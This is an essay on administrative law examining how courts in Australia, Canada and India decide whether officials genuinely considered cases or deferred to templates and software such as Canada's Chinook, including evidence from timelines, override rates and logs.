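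Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted the majority's account as a fair description of how people usually decide things, but not as a test. He would have asked whether Celantano was acting within the office's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. Kerr thought that a letter Celantano had dictated and then signed unread would be a decision even if it had been mistyped, and he saw no difference when the error came from a template. He objected that the majority's test would let an agency disown a decision by asserting that its official had privately meant something else. The majority recognised that the outcome might seem unfair but did not expect the situation to arise often. Kerr doubted this, given how much officials now rely on automated systems.

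Kerr noted that the tax office had chosen not to argue that the letter was a legally invalid decision. That argument would have required it to identify a legal error, whereas the case it made required only evidence that nobody had made up their mind. The court refused to let Pintarich add late arguments based on contract and estoppel, a doctrine that can hold people to assurances others have relied on. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018). Even a senior tax officer thought the affair was "a bad look", the remark that gave the journal article *‘It is a bad look’* its title.

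The majority's reasoning gives agencies an awkward advantage, because the official who can testify that he never reached a conclusion works for the agency, and the person who received the letter can do little to contradict him. A benefits office that mistakenly sent out an approval could try the same argument, and would have a better chance of succeeding if its staff had not read the approval.

The reasoning also creates a problem for agencies that want to fully automate decisions. If a decision requires a mental process, a letter that a program issues without human involvement may not count as a decision unless a statute provides that it does. Kerr mentioned an Australian law on registering business names with such a provision.

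It is less clear how *Pintarich* applies to an official who signs recommendations. The trial judge looked for a process of "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", in the words of AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). By that standard, the benefits officer's 200 refusals might not be decisions at all, and the claims would remain undecided. The appeal majority relied on the narrower point that nobody had reached a conclusion. The benefits officer probably did reach one, in a minimal sense, because she saw the word "refusal" and meant to refuse, whereas Celantano did not know what his letter contained. On this view, her refusals would be decisions, and the claimants could ask a court to set them aside for lack of genuine consideration.

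## What evidence shows that the official decided, and not the tool?

A claimant who asks a court to set aside one of the 200 refusals has to prove how the benefits officer reasoned, usually without being able to question her. Because the claimant bears the burden of proof, the official wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Carrascalao*, the 2017 case about two visa cancellations, the Federal Court of Australia added that judges will not lightly find that an official failed to engage with a case, and need "clear evidence" to do so.

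Claimants therefore argue from the available evidence, which includes how long the official had to decide, how often she agreed with the tool's recommendations, what she signed and what the office's systems recorded.

### Time

The evidence about time in *Carrascalao* was unusually good, partly by accident. At 4.15 pm on 14 December 2016, a court set aside the minister's earlier decisions to cancel the visas of Mr Carrascalao and Mr Taulahi, and ordered their immediate release. The men were still in detention about four hours later, when the minister cancelled their visas again. Some of the evidence about that evening emerged because the Chief Justice demanded an explanation for the delay in releasing them. The minister had also written the time beside each signature.

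The department emailed about 370 pages on Carrascalao to the minister's office at 7.37 pm, and about 330 pages on Taulahi at 7.43 pm. The judges allowed five minutes for printing, so the minister could not have seen the Carrascalao bundle before 7.42 or the Taulahi bundle before 7.48. An official had told colleagues not to show him drafts, which ruled out an earlier start. He cancelled Taulahi's visa at 8.18 and Carrascalao's at 8.25. He had at most 43 minutes to consider both cases, or about 3.7 seconds per page. If he spent the 30 minutes from 7.48 to 8.18 on Taulahi alone, he had 13 minutes for Carrascalao, or about 2.1 seconds per page.

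These figures make the minister look a little worse than he was. Both bundles contained the same 65-page judgment, and some of the other attachments were general material about motorcycle gangs. The department's two submissions and two sets of draft reasons came to only 41 pages, which he could have read at about a page a minute. But the submissions directed him to the attachments, and he signed a statement that he had given "full consideration to all of the information before me". His reasons also said repeatedly that he had "noted", "accepted" or "considered" something. The judges reasoned that each of these words should mean he had formed a view, and that forming so many views takes time. They concluded that 43 minutes was too short, however he had divided it.

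*McQueen* (2024) allows ministers to rely on an accurate summary, so a minister in the same position might now argue that only the 41 pages count. The useful figure is therefore the time per page of required reading, and the required reading may be much shorter than the whole file.

The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019) depended on when the minister had started reading. Frederick Chetcuti came to Australia from Malta at age two and served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. On 14 August 2017 a judge quashed an earlier cancellation of his visa, with the minister's consent. Staff had put about 130 pages for a new decision on the minister's desk by 9.16 that morning. His office learned of the court order at 10.14 at the earliest, and he signed the new cancellation at 10.25. He had 69 minutes to read the pages if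 he started at 9.16, or about 32 seconds per page, but at most 11 minutes, or about five seconds per page, if he waited for the court order.

The minister accepted that 11 minutes would have been too short. The trial judge had needed more than 20 minutes to read one 46-page attachment, and at that speed the whole bundle would have taken him nearly an hour. But he thought Chetcuti had not proved the later start, which would have left the minister only 11 minutes, so he ruled for the minister.

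Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. The department's cover note had asked the minister to consider the papers "following" the end of the court case, and at 10.14 a legal officer wrote that the minister was "now able to consider the submission". However, a note in the office's document system showed that someone expected him to read the papers while he waited. The majority gave most weight to a mistake in the form he signed. In it, he confirmed that he had considered all the information provided "by, or on behalf of" Chetcuti, who had provided none because nobody had told him about the new decision. The majority thought that a minister who had read for long enough would probably have noticed and corrected the mistake.

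Justice O'Callaghan dissented. He thought the minister had probably read the papers while waiting for an order he knew was coming, and that a standard phrase left on a form had no bearing on how long the minister had read. This is a fair objection, since careful readers sign standard wording too. The majority had other evidence, but the case would have been close without the mistake.

On 2 July 2019, the day Chetcuti won that appeal, another minister cancelled his visa for a third time, after spending about an hour with more than 160 pages. Justice Bromberg (2020) upheld this decision in *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs*. He reasoned that time alone can decide a case only when the official clearly had too little of it to do even a cursory job. Otherwise, a court has to look at the substance of what the official did, because having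 enough time for a cursory job doesn't show that he did a proper one. The minister had a detailed submission to help him, and his reasons showed that he understood how long Chetcuti had lived in Australia and how hard removal would be.

| Decision | Time available | Pages | Seconds per page | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrascalao and Taulahi, 2016 | At most 43 minutes | About 700 | 3.7 | Set aside |
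| Chetcuti, 2017, on the majority's finding | At most 11 minutes | About 130 | 5.1 | Set aside |
| Chetcuti, 2019 | About 60 minutes | More than 160 | About 22 | Upheld |

At 2.4 minutes per claim, the benefits officer has 144 seconds per page for a one-page form, far more than any of these ministers had. For a 30-page file with medical reports, the officer has 4.8 seconds per page, slightly less than the minister had in the 2017 *Chetcuti* decision.

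But 2.4 minutes is an average. The officer might have spent one minute on each of 150 simple claims, which would have left 6.6 minutes for each of the other 50. The judges in *Carrascalao* could conclude that 43 minutes was too short for two long files, however the time was divided. That reasoning doesn't extend to 200 claims of mixed length, so a claimant needs to know how long the officer spent on that particular claim. The daily total alone would be sufficient evidence only if nearly all the files were long.

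How long an official spent on a case is also poor evidence that they missed a particular document. The *Carrascalao* judges refused to infer that the minister had ignored the few pages sent by Carrascalao's lawyer. Donnelly considers this finding, among others, inconsistent with the main ruling. But Carrascalao had to prove that the minister had ignored the pages, so uncertainty was enough for the minister to win on that point.

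### What a court may infer from silence

The ministers could have cleared up much of this by giving evidence, but they gave none in either of the cases they lost. Under the Australian rule in *Jones v Dunkel* (1959), if a party could have called an obvious witness but didn't, and doesn't explain why, the court may infer that the witness would not have helped that party. It may also draw other inferences against the party with more confidence. The rule applies an idea from an English case of 1774, that courts should weigh evidence according to what each side had the power to produce.

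In *Carrascalao* neither the minister nor his chief of staff gave evidence, and the judges said this reinforced the conclusion they had already drawn from the timeline. They relied partly on a 1996 case that another minister had lost. That minister had to consider a set of written representations that would have taken some days to read, and he had a few days at most. The trial judge adjourned the case so that the minister could give evidence, but the minister relied instead on an adviser, who testified that the minister's normal practice was "reading everything".

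Judges hesitate to draw inferences from a minister's failure to testify, because ministers would have little time for other work if they had to defend every decision in court. The *Chetcuti* majority avoided this problem by relying on the absence of evidence from the minister's staff instead. Ms McGill, who handled communications between the minister's office and the department, could probably have told the court when he started reading. Nobody called her as a witness, so the majority was more confident in concluding that he had started late.

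The rule doesn't allow a court to assume that the missing evidence would have been damaging, or to base a finding on a guess. In the 2020 case, Chetcuti's lawyer had sent new material about two and a half hours before the third cancellation, and the minister did not consider it. The minister's counsel declined an opportunity to put in evidence about what the minister had known. Bromberg inferred that someone had probably told the minister about the material. But he would not infer that the minister had wrongly believed the law forbade him to look at it, because it was at least as likely that the minister was in a hurry.

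A benefits officer has no ministerial duties to excuse her from giving evidence. If her office offered no statement from her, a court applying the Australian rule could hold that against the office more readily than it could against a minister. The claimant would first have to produce some evidence, such as a log showing that the officer had the file open for nine seconds.

### Signing every draft

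Moses Folau tried to prove rubber-stamping from a minister's record in other people's cases. Folau, a New Zealand citizen who had lived in Australia since he was a child, lost his visa in March 2016 because of his convictions for violence. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Folau v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), his lawyers used a notice to admit, which lists facts that the other side must dispute within 14 days. One listed fact was that other people had written all the minister's reasons for refusing and cancelling visas on character grounds since he took office in December 2014. Another was that he had signed them all without making or requesting changes. The minister's lawyers replied that he neither admitted nor disputed this, which counted as admitting it under the court's rules.

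Folau accepted that a minister may adopt someone else's draft if it reflects his own reasoning. But these decisions involve many value judgments, such as how much risk the public should bear and how much a child's interests should count. Two people who agree that a visa should be cancelled would rarely weigh everything the same way. One draft might happen to match the minister's thinking exactly, but it was hardly credible that every draft had done so for almost 15 months. Folau argued that the minister must have been asking whether each draft was defensible, rather than what he himself thought.

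All three judges ruled against him, but Justices Murphy and Burley, who discussed the point at greatest length, accepted much of his argument. They called the practice "a cause for concern" and said that a minister may not merely rubber-stamp his department's reasons. They also saw that it undercut Parliament's scheme. A personal decision by the minister takes away the visa holder's right to go to a tribunal, so Parliament presumably expected the minister to contribute something of his own.

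Even so, they treated the issue as a question of fact about Folau's own case. The minister had received all the relevant papers. He had marked a form to show that he wanted to decide the case personally, chosen cancellation from a list of options, and signed both the decision and the reasons. The two judges regarded these as, in effect, express statements that he had made the decision for the reasons given. His record in other cases was evidence against this but did not outweigh them. Justice Collier added that the case had no timeline like the one in *Carrascalao*. On the evidence, the briefing could have reached the minister at any time in the seven weeks before he signed.

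It seems odd to give a signature so much weight when the complaint is that the official signs everything. Two years later, Justice Murphy joined the majority in *Chetcuti*, who refused to believe a very similar signed statement and noted that contrary evidence can easily displace a broad, self-serving statement. The contrary evidence there came from the case itself, whereas Folau had only a pattern from other cases.

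The pattern was also weaker evidence than it looks. The admission covered only refusals and cancellations, and the department had written the draft reasons for use if the minister decided to cancel. If he had looked at 300 files and let 100 people keep their visas, those 100 would not have appeared in the record. Folau had proved that the minister never edited the drafts he used, but not that he always did what his department expected. The judgment also doesn't give the number of decisions, which could have been ten or several hundred.

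Justices Murphy and Burley suggested that a more detailed notice, or written questions that the minister would have to answer, might help a future claimant supply the missing evidence. The claimant could ask how many files the minister received, how many people he allowed to stay, and how often he circled "please discuss", an option on the forms in *Carrascalao*.

### What a run of agreement can prove

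A benefits claimant with better data than Folau could calculate the chance that an attentive officer would agree with the program's recommendation every time. If such an officer would depart from it in 3% of files, the chance of *n* agreements in a row is 0.97 to the power of *n*.

If an attentive officer would depart from the tool's recommendation in 3% of files, she has about a 22% chance of getting through 50 files without an override, so such a run is weak evidence that she was inattentive. The chance falls to about 0.2% for a full day of 200 files, and to less than one in a trillion for the 1,000 files she signs in a five-day week. After a week without an override, it is no longer believable that she was attentive and would have departed in 3% of files.

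This calculation assumes that the outcome of each file is independent of the others, which may not be true of real files. Suppose the 1,000 claims arrive in 20 batches of 50 similar claims, and the program is either right about a whole batch or wrong about all of it. If it is wrong about 3% of batches, the chance that it is right about all 20 is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54%. An attentive officer would then be more likely than not to sign all 1,000. Before relying on the one-in-a-trillion figure, a claimant's expert would need to check whether the program's mistakes come in clusters, as they might if it misreads one type of medical certificate.

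The best way to estimate the 3% figure is to have experienced officers decide a random sample of files without seeing the recommendations, then compare their decisions with the program's. The officer's own override rate can't be used, because that is what the claimant is trying to test. Having colleagues review her files with the recommendations in view would not help much either, since they might also defer to the program. If the experienced officers differed from the program in 15 files out of 500, the estimate would be 3%, with a range of roughly 1.8% to 4.9% to allow for chance. Even at 1.8%, the probability that an attentive officer would sign 1,000 independent files without an override is about 1 in 77 million.

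The office could reasonably reply that some of those 15 disagreements might be cases where either answer was acceptable. An officer who saw the recommendation might have found it persuasive, and the law allows officials to take advice. Attentive officers therefore probably depart from advice they have seen less often than they differ from advice they haven't seen. If they departed from it in one file in 1,000, a week without an override would be unremarkable, since the chance of one would be about 37%.

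The officer's agreement rate is more revealing when it covers only recommendations that were plainly wrong on the papers in the file. Suppose there were 30 of these among the 1,000, and that the officer always follows the program when it is right. If she caught all 30 errors, her overall agreement rate would be 97%. If she caught 15, it would be 98.5%, and if she caught none, 100%. These overall rates span only three percentage points, but her agreement rates on the 30 files would be 0%, 50% and 100%.

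This test needs far fewer files, because five files with plain errors are much better evidence than 50 ordinary ones. An officer who always signs will sign 50 ordinary files in a row, but an attentive officer will also do so about 22% of the time, so that run is only 4.6 times as likely from the officer who always signs. Suppose instead that five files contain plain errors, and that an attentive officer catches each error 80% of the time. If the misses are independent, she would miss all five only 0.032% of the time. An officer who always signs would miss all five every time, so that result is 3,125 times as likely from that officer.

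Finding those files is the hard part. Successful appeals would supply some, but only from people who appealed, and some claimants win appeals with evidence that the officer never had. A software fault that the office discovers later would be a better source, because the office could identify every affected claim whether or not anyone complained.

None of this establishes what happened in any one claimant's case. Even an officer who signs everything without reading will give 970 of the 1,000 claimants the same result as an attentive colleague would. A court might therefore refuse those 970 a remedy even if it accepted that nobody had considered their claims. The other 30 have the best cases, but they may need the office's data to find out who they are.

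### The wording of the decision

An official's written reasons can sometimes show that she wasn't paying attention, but they are much weaker evidence that she was. Anyone can sign a statement that they considered all the evidence, and a template can add it to every letter. In *Carrascalao*, the repeated claims to have "considered" things weakened the minister's case because they implied more reading than he'd had time for.

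Copied errors are better evidence, but their value depends on how obvious and important they are. The minister left two mistakes in the draft reasons for Chetcuti's third cancellation. The draft wrongly described some material as secret, and was confused about whether an earlier warning had come from a minister or the department. Chetcuti's lawyers had already complained about how the 2017 reasons treated an earlier warning. Bromberg accepted that a close reading of the papers would have revealed both mistakes, but thought them too minor to show that the minister had not engaged with the substance. A person can think carefully about whether to deport someone and still miss a mislabelled attachment. Giving the wrong crime or leaving out the children would be stronger evidence that the minister had not considered the case properly.

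Generative AI has added a new kind of copied error, the citation of a case that doesn't exist. In October 2025 the Bombay High Court quashed an income tax assessment against KMG Wires. According to ThePrint, India's National Faceless Assessment Centre had assessed the company's income at 27.91 crore rupees (279.1 million), although the company had declared 3.09 crore. The officer had relied on three cases that, according to the judges, "do not exist at all" (Bar & Bench, *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer*). The judges said that officials with such powers must check AI results and not rely on them blindly.

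The officer had also disallowed some of the company's purchases on the ground that a supplier had not answered a notice, although the supplier had sent a detailed reply, with documents, confirming the transaction, according to the headnote to *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC (Bombay High Court)*. The judges sent the case back for a fresh decision. They also ordered the officer to give the company at least seven days to respond to any earlier rulings he wanted to rely on, as LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'; Bombay High Court Quashes Income Tax Assessment* reports.

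The invented cases prove that nobody looked them up, but not that the officer let software decide how much tax was due. He might have worked out the figure himself and then asked a chatbot for authorities to support it. The unread reply is better evidence on that question. It directly addressed whether the purchases were real, and an officer who overlooked it had not considered the company's case, whoever or whatever wrote the order. The court's stated ground was a breach of natural justice, meaning fair procedure, so it did not have to decide who had really made the assessment.

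The Supreme Court of India took a similar short cut on 2 September 2026. A customs official had imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on a man for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, Justice Datta (2026) checked the official's citations one by one. Some cases did not exist or had false references, and others were real but did not support the official's point. Datta thought it unnecessary to go into the merits, and the Court set the penalty aside, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Penalty* (2026). The Gujarat High Court had dismissed the man's challenge in January.

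In other Indian cases, officials have conceded the point. Thyagarajan reports in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* that a state tax officer admitted using AI to draft an order that cited non-existent and irrelevant judgments. Joshi reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* that the customs department agreed to withdraw an order against a logistics company and reconsider the matter. An admission is the best evidence a claimant can get, but these came only after someone noticed faulty citations, which anyone with a law database could check.

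This evidence may not last. An office can add a program that checks whether each cited case exists, and its orders will then cite real cases that the official still hasn't read.

### Logs, training and sworn statements

Office software can record when an official opened a file, which attachments she viewed and for how long, and whether she changed anything. These logs are strongest as evidence that something did not happen. If a benefits officer never opened a claimant's hospital letter, and no accurate summary of it was on her screen, she cannot have considered it. If she had the letter open for six minutes, she may have read it twice or been away from her desk.

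Officials can also create records with a court in mind. After the third *Chetcuti* cancellation, a department official emailed the minister's adviser to confirm how long the minister had spent on the papers, and the adviser replied that it was an hour in total. Nobody disputed this figure, so the court avoided the argument about starting times that had decided the previous case. But an office that knows judges will consider the time spent could program its software to disable the "approve" button for the first two minutes. The logs would then show at least two minutes on every claim, whatever the officer was doing.

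A log of overrides is harder to produce without thought. If an officer departed from 12 of the tool's last 400 recommendations and wrote a sensible sentence about each, her office has a good answer to the charge that she signs everything. A claimant should still ask which way the overrides went, because an officer who only turns approvals into refusals may be reading only the files that the tool recommends approving.

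Training materials can prove that a rule fettered officials' discretion, but a slide telling staff to use their own judgment is weak evidence that they had the time and freedom to do so. Internal messages about workload may be more informative. In *Carrascalao*, an email from the chief of staff about how important "the success of this policy" was to the minister helped the judges conclude that the minister had put himself under pressure to decide before the men were released.

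A sworn statement from the officer is the most direct evidence, but months later she is unlikely to remember one claim out of 200 from a single day. She can honestly describe only her usual practice, and in *Carrascalao*, testimony that the minister usually read everything was not enough. She may also sincerely believe that she considered each claim. The judges accepted that the minister might have believed this about himself, but held that his belief did not settle the matter when he had not had enough time.

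Kazim and Tomlinson divide challenges to software-assisted decisions into simple and complex ones. In a simple case, the claimant can point to something relevant that the official left out, such as the hospital letter, and the court needn't ask whether automation bias was the cause. In a complex case, the claimant must show that officials have become too dependent on the software, for example with evidence that they refuse everyone it marks as high risk. Kazim and Tomlinson expect few officials to admit that they simply follow the software's recommendations, and think the habit is likely to develop gradually. It is therefore more likely to show up in data about many decisions than in any single file.

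They add that this works only if the government collects the data, keeps it in enough detail and makes it public, none of which claimants can take for granted. A claimant would want each recommendation alongside the final decision, the officer's identity in coded form, the time spent and the result of any appeal. An office-wide figure could hide one officer who overrides often and ten who never do. Even without publication, a claimant may be able to get data through the court, as Folau did with his notice to admit. But his experience also shows how easily a claimant who can't see what the office holds can ask for the wrong facts.

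Because claimants bear the burden of proof, an office that never records when officials override the tool may be harder to challenge than one whose careful records show no overrides. A court can draw an adverse inference when an office fails to call a witness who knows how often officials overrode the tool, but it can do so much less easily when the office truthfully replies that nobody has counted.

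## Why have fettering challenges to Canadian visa software failed?

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada keeps its officers' visa decisions and reasons, but each day it deletes the material their processing software has generated. An applicant who claims that the software fettered an officer's discretion therefore has little evidence to show a judge. Canada's Federal Court has repeatedly rejected such claims since 2023, though it has set aside several of the refusals because the officers' reasons did not address the applicants' evidence.

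### What Chinook does

IRCC staff built the software, called Chinook, in Microsoft Excel and introduced it in 2018. The department's main record system spreads each application over several screens, which can load slowly in offices with poor internet connections. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, Chinook can assign an officer a set of applications and show their key information in one window.

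The Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) describes how an officer uses the software. One module sorts applicants' information into columns, such as age and marital status. The officer can open the applicant's documents at the same time and leave herself working notes. She then decides in another module, which offers ready-made reasons for refusal that she can adapt to the applicant. The decision and any reasons for refusal then go into the main system.

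IRCC maintains that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that the software has a "decision-maker module", but the name is weak evidence against IRCC's claim, since the module may just be where officers enter their decisions.

If IRCC is right, Chinook gives officers no recommendation to treat as final, so a fettering complaint fits it poorly. A court could reject every complaint about Chinook and still find that the benefits officer had fettered her discretion, because she does see a recommendation.

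Chinook could influence an officer less directly, though. Its columns have room for an applicant's age, but not for a long explanation of why an engineer wants to study hotel management. The officer can open that explanation, but she may feel that she already has what she needs. The menu of ready-made reasons could also influence her. An officer who has to write her own explanation for a refusal may find that she doesn't have a good one, and choosing a sentence from a menu removes that check. The menu also saves effort only when she refuses, because only refusals need a written rationale.

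IRCC says Chinook lets officers process up to 35% more applications, depending on the office. At that rate, an application that took ten minutes would take about 7.4. The department says that officers spend less time waiting for screens to load and review applications as thoroughly as before. But IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, also mentions "shorter review time per application". It puts the gain at 18–30% in a 2020 sample of overseas offices. The published figures do not separate time saved on waiting from time saved on reading.

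### Objections to the software as such

In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who was refused a work permit argued that the decision was "based on artificial intelligence generated by Microsoft in the form of 'Chinook' software", as quoted in CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*. IRCC says that Chinook does not use AI and that Microsoft did not make it. According to Karas and Asadi's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026), Justice Brown rejected the argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. He also held that a decision's reasonableness does not depend on whether AI was involved. In its briefing, IRCC interprets the case to mean that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant, and that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

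That reading goes too far for a fettering claim, because proof that an officer entered the refusal doesn't show how she reached it. The housing minister in *Lavender* had also issued his own refusal, and he still lost. But the applicant in *Haghshenas* had no evidence that the officer had deferred to anything. Karas and Asadi read the ruling more narrowly, as requiring applicants to connect the software to a specific legal error.

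Afzal Raja, a restaurant owner from Iran, applied for a work permit to open a restaurant in Ontario. In the Federal Court case *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), he argued that Chinook produced notes on many applications in a fraction of the usual time, so his had not been adequately assessed. Justice Ahmed found no evidence linking the software to any unfairness in Raja's case. The judge added that Chinook was "not intended to process, assess evidence, or make decisions on applications", and that Raja had offered nothing to contradict this.

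A claim of de facto fettering depends on how officers use a tool, and the tool's intended purpose is weak evidence of that. The officer's reasons were better evidence against Raja's claim. The officer noted that Georgina had only about 45,000 people, that Raja had not secured premises and that his sales forecasts looked high for such a competitive business. The officer also wrongly stated that the company's papers did not list him as a director, which Ahmed considered a minor error. Those details could hardly have come from a menu of stock sentences, so someone had evidently looked at the business plan.

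Later applicants tried to infer reliance on Chinook from how officers had behaved. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes two of these cases. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman pointed out that the officer had decided quickly and given similar reasons for refusing her and her relatives. The court replied that the family had all relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook. The court said that using it does not raise an issue "in itself and without clear evidence", which Mondaq suggests may be developing into a new standard of proof. Yazdani's *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (2026) reports that the court also rejected a claim of "mass refusal" of entrepreneurs' work permits in *Kamyab* (2026).

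### Stock sentences that did not fit the applicant

Applicants have done better by challenging officers' reasons. Since *Vavilov*, Canadian courts have normally asked whether a decision was reasonable, meaning that the reasons are logical and justify the result given the evidence and the law. Visa officers can give short reasons because they decide so many applications, but they must respond to the applicant's main points.

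Farshid Safarian, an Iranian industrial engineer, wanted to take a Master of Business Administration (MBA) in Canada. In the Federal Court's *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond observed that the officer's notes consisted largely of stock sentences that seemed to come from Chinook. He did not object to stock sentences as long as he could see that the officer had thought about the facts. But the officer had doubted the study plan because Safarian's earlier degree was in another field, he had held the same job for seven years, and his employer had promised him a higher position without mentioning a higher salary. People often take an MBA after studying something else and working for a while. Grammond called the officer's reasons "devoid of logic" and set the refusal aside.

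At the hearing, the minister's lawyer suggested a better reason. The employer's letter listed duties almost identical to those of Safarian's current job, so perhaps the degree would not have changed his work. Grammond refused to rely on this because the officer's notes did not mention it, and the letter might have been describing the current job.

Five days later, Grammond decided *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) in the Federal Court. Kimia Khosravi had trained as an engineer and worked in the oil and gas industry before becoming a tour guide. She wanted to study hotel management so that she could open a resort on family land in northern Iran. The officer used three stock sentences about her studies, one of which called the course redundant given her previous education and employment. Grammond said the officer needed to explain why, "perhaps in one sentence". The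 officer had not, so Grammond concluded that the officer "simply did not consider the facts" and had apparently produced the reasons by "ticking boxes". He did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but he warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of an application.

An Australian claimant would have to prove something very similar to show a lack of genuine consideration. Khosravi did so with her own study plan and three sentences from the officer, without needing a timeline or a computer log.

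### *Mehrara* and the missing material

Fatemah Mehrara made the fullest attempt to challenge Chinook itself in court. She was a 38-year-old Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, whose production workshop had stopped operating during the COVID-19 pandemic. Royal Roads University in Canada had accepted her for a master's degree in management, which she said would help her run a workshop successfully. An officer refused her a study permit, doubting that the degree made sense for her and that she would return to Iran afterwards. The officer wrote in the file notes that the application had been processed "with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

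Her evidence included a 1,105-page affidavit by Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches the department's software. Justice Battista accepted it as background but gave no weight to the many passages he considered legal argument. The affidavit also had gaps. For example, Tao did not know whether Chinook still showed officers historical trends.

Mehrara gave three grounds for inferring that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, but Battista called the claim "speculative". The officer had not produced the software's user manuals, but Battista saw no reasonable connection between that and her ability to decide independently. Her sworn statement resembled another officer's in a similar case, but the lawyers who helped draft it might have chosen the wording. Mehrara's lawyers estimated how little time the officer could have spent on the file. Battista rejected the estimate because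 it relied on untested assumptions and the minister disputed it.

Mehrara had no evidence like the emails and signed times that had supported such inferences in Australia. Her lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, has pointed to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes reviewing each temporary residence application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how long this officer spent on Mehrara's application.

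Mehrara also asked the court to stop presuming that officers had considered all the evidence in cases processed with Chinook. She argued that software that organises and summarises an application makes it more likely that the officer never looked at the rest of the evidence. Battista kept the presumption because, without it, officers would have to list and analyse every document they received, which would make a system with so many applications unworkable.

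The presumption requires the applicant to prove that the officer missed something, but Battista said this should not be difficult when the evidence is important. If an officer doesn't mention one of twelve bank statements, a court will assume that she saw it. If she doubts the purpose of a course and doesn't discuss the applicant's explanation of it, the court can infer that she didn't consider it. The presumption therefore gives an officer little protection when she overlooks the main evidence, but much more when she overlooks a lesser document that might have changed the result of a close case. A column view could easily lead an officer to overlook a lesser document.

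The dispute about records was harder. Mehrara said the court could not review the decision properly without the officer's working notes, the Chinook spreadsheet and any risk indicators, which are warnings to officers about trends that concern the department. But IRCC had not kept the Chinook material. The working notes were definitely lost, but according to the evidence, everything else in the spreadsheet also appeared in the main system. Mehrara's file in that system showed "N/A" for risk indicators, and the officer testified that she didn't know what risk indicators were.

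A Chinook manual compares working notes to a "post-it note". Battista accepted that the notes are evidence of an officer's thought process, but considered those thoughts "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to whether the officer's final reasons are good enough. Those reasons replace whatever the officer jotted down earlier, and Battista thought judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine every passing thought.

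This makes sense when the complaint is that the reasons are bad, but in a fettering claim the applicant has to prove what the officer was thinking. A working note saying "good plan, but always refuse these" would be her best evidence. Battista avoided this difficulty by treating the case as essentially about a mismatch between Mehrara's evidence and the officer's reasons. He could decide that from the evidence and reasons alone, so nothing about Chinook was relevant. Mehrara had developed the fettering argument only after the court gave her permission to proceed, and she did not need it because her ordinary complaint was strong.

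A future applicant could make the software her main argument from the start, but the notes would probably be gone before she learned of the refusal. Battista recognised part of this problem, saying that in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators, the record might be incomplete without the software's material, and that systematic daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". He wrote that the duty to justify public power would be "hollow without a basic understanding of how the exercise of that power occurs". But he drew no inference against IRCC from the deletion, and his judgment did not order IRCC to stop deleting the notes.

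Mehrara won on other grounds. The officer thought that travelling with her son would weaken her ties to Iran, but did not explain why, even though her husband was staying there. Battista noted that by this logic officers would refuse anyone who came with a relative. The officer had also questioned the "logical progression" of Mehrara's studies without addressing her detailed account of the business and the skills she lacked. Battista sent her application and her son's to a different officer. He states in his introduction that no fettering occurred, but his analysis supports only the conclusion that Mehrara had not proved it.

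### Reasons as a substitute for proof

The Federal Court rejected a similar argument in *Ilyas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025). Imran Ilyas, who ran an educational business in Pakistan, wanted to visit Canada to explore the market. The department's system showed three entries on the day of his refusal, all timed at 4:47:48 pm, and he argued that Chinook had probably made the decision without a human. Justice Thorne found no evidence for this and noted that the file included an officer's identification number. IRCC's description of Chinook also suggests an innocent explanation for the identical times. Officers prepare their decisions and reasons in the tool, which could then transfer everything to the main system at once.

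Thorne still had "little difficulty" in setting the refusal aside. The officer had written that the purpose of the trip was "insufficiently substantiated" but had not said why. The minister's lawyer pointed out that Ilyas had supplied no itinerary. Thorne agreed that this might have been a valid reason to refuse, but the officer had not given it.

Raja and Ilyas made similar complaints about the software, and neither could prove them. Raja lost because the officer had engaged with his business plan, while Ilyas won because the officer hadn't explained anything. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) finds the same pattern more widely. Broad attacks on automation have generally failed, while attacks on specific faults in an officer's reasoning have succeeded more often.

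This approach helps applicants because they don't have to find out how the software works or obtain records that no longer exist. It treats an officer who skims a file the same as one who relies on a defective summary, which seems fair, since both harm the applicant equally. The rule against adding reasons later also matters more when software is involved, because it stops a department from letting an officer click a stock sentence and then having a lawyer work out a proper justification once somebody sues.

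Good writing can satisfy a court that examines only the reasons, which is a serious weakness in this kind of review. Grammond wanted perhaps one more sentence about why hotel management was redundant for a tour guide. A language model could read Khosravi's study plan and write that sentence in seconds, whether or not the officer had any view of her own. Mehrara, Khosravi and Safarian won because the text in their files was crude. If IRCC gave its officers a better drafting tool, decisions made with just as little thought might survive review, and improving the drafts would cost less than giving officers more time to read.

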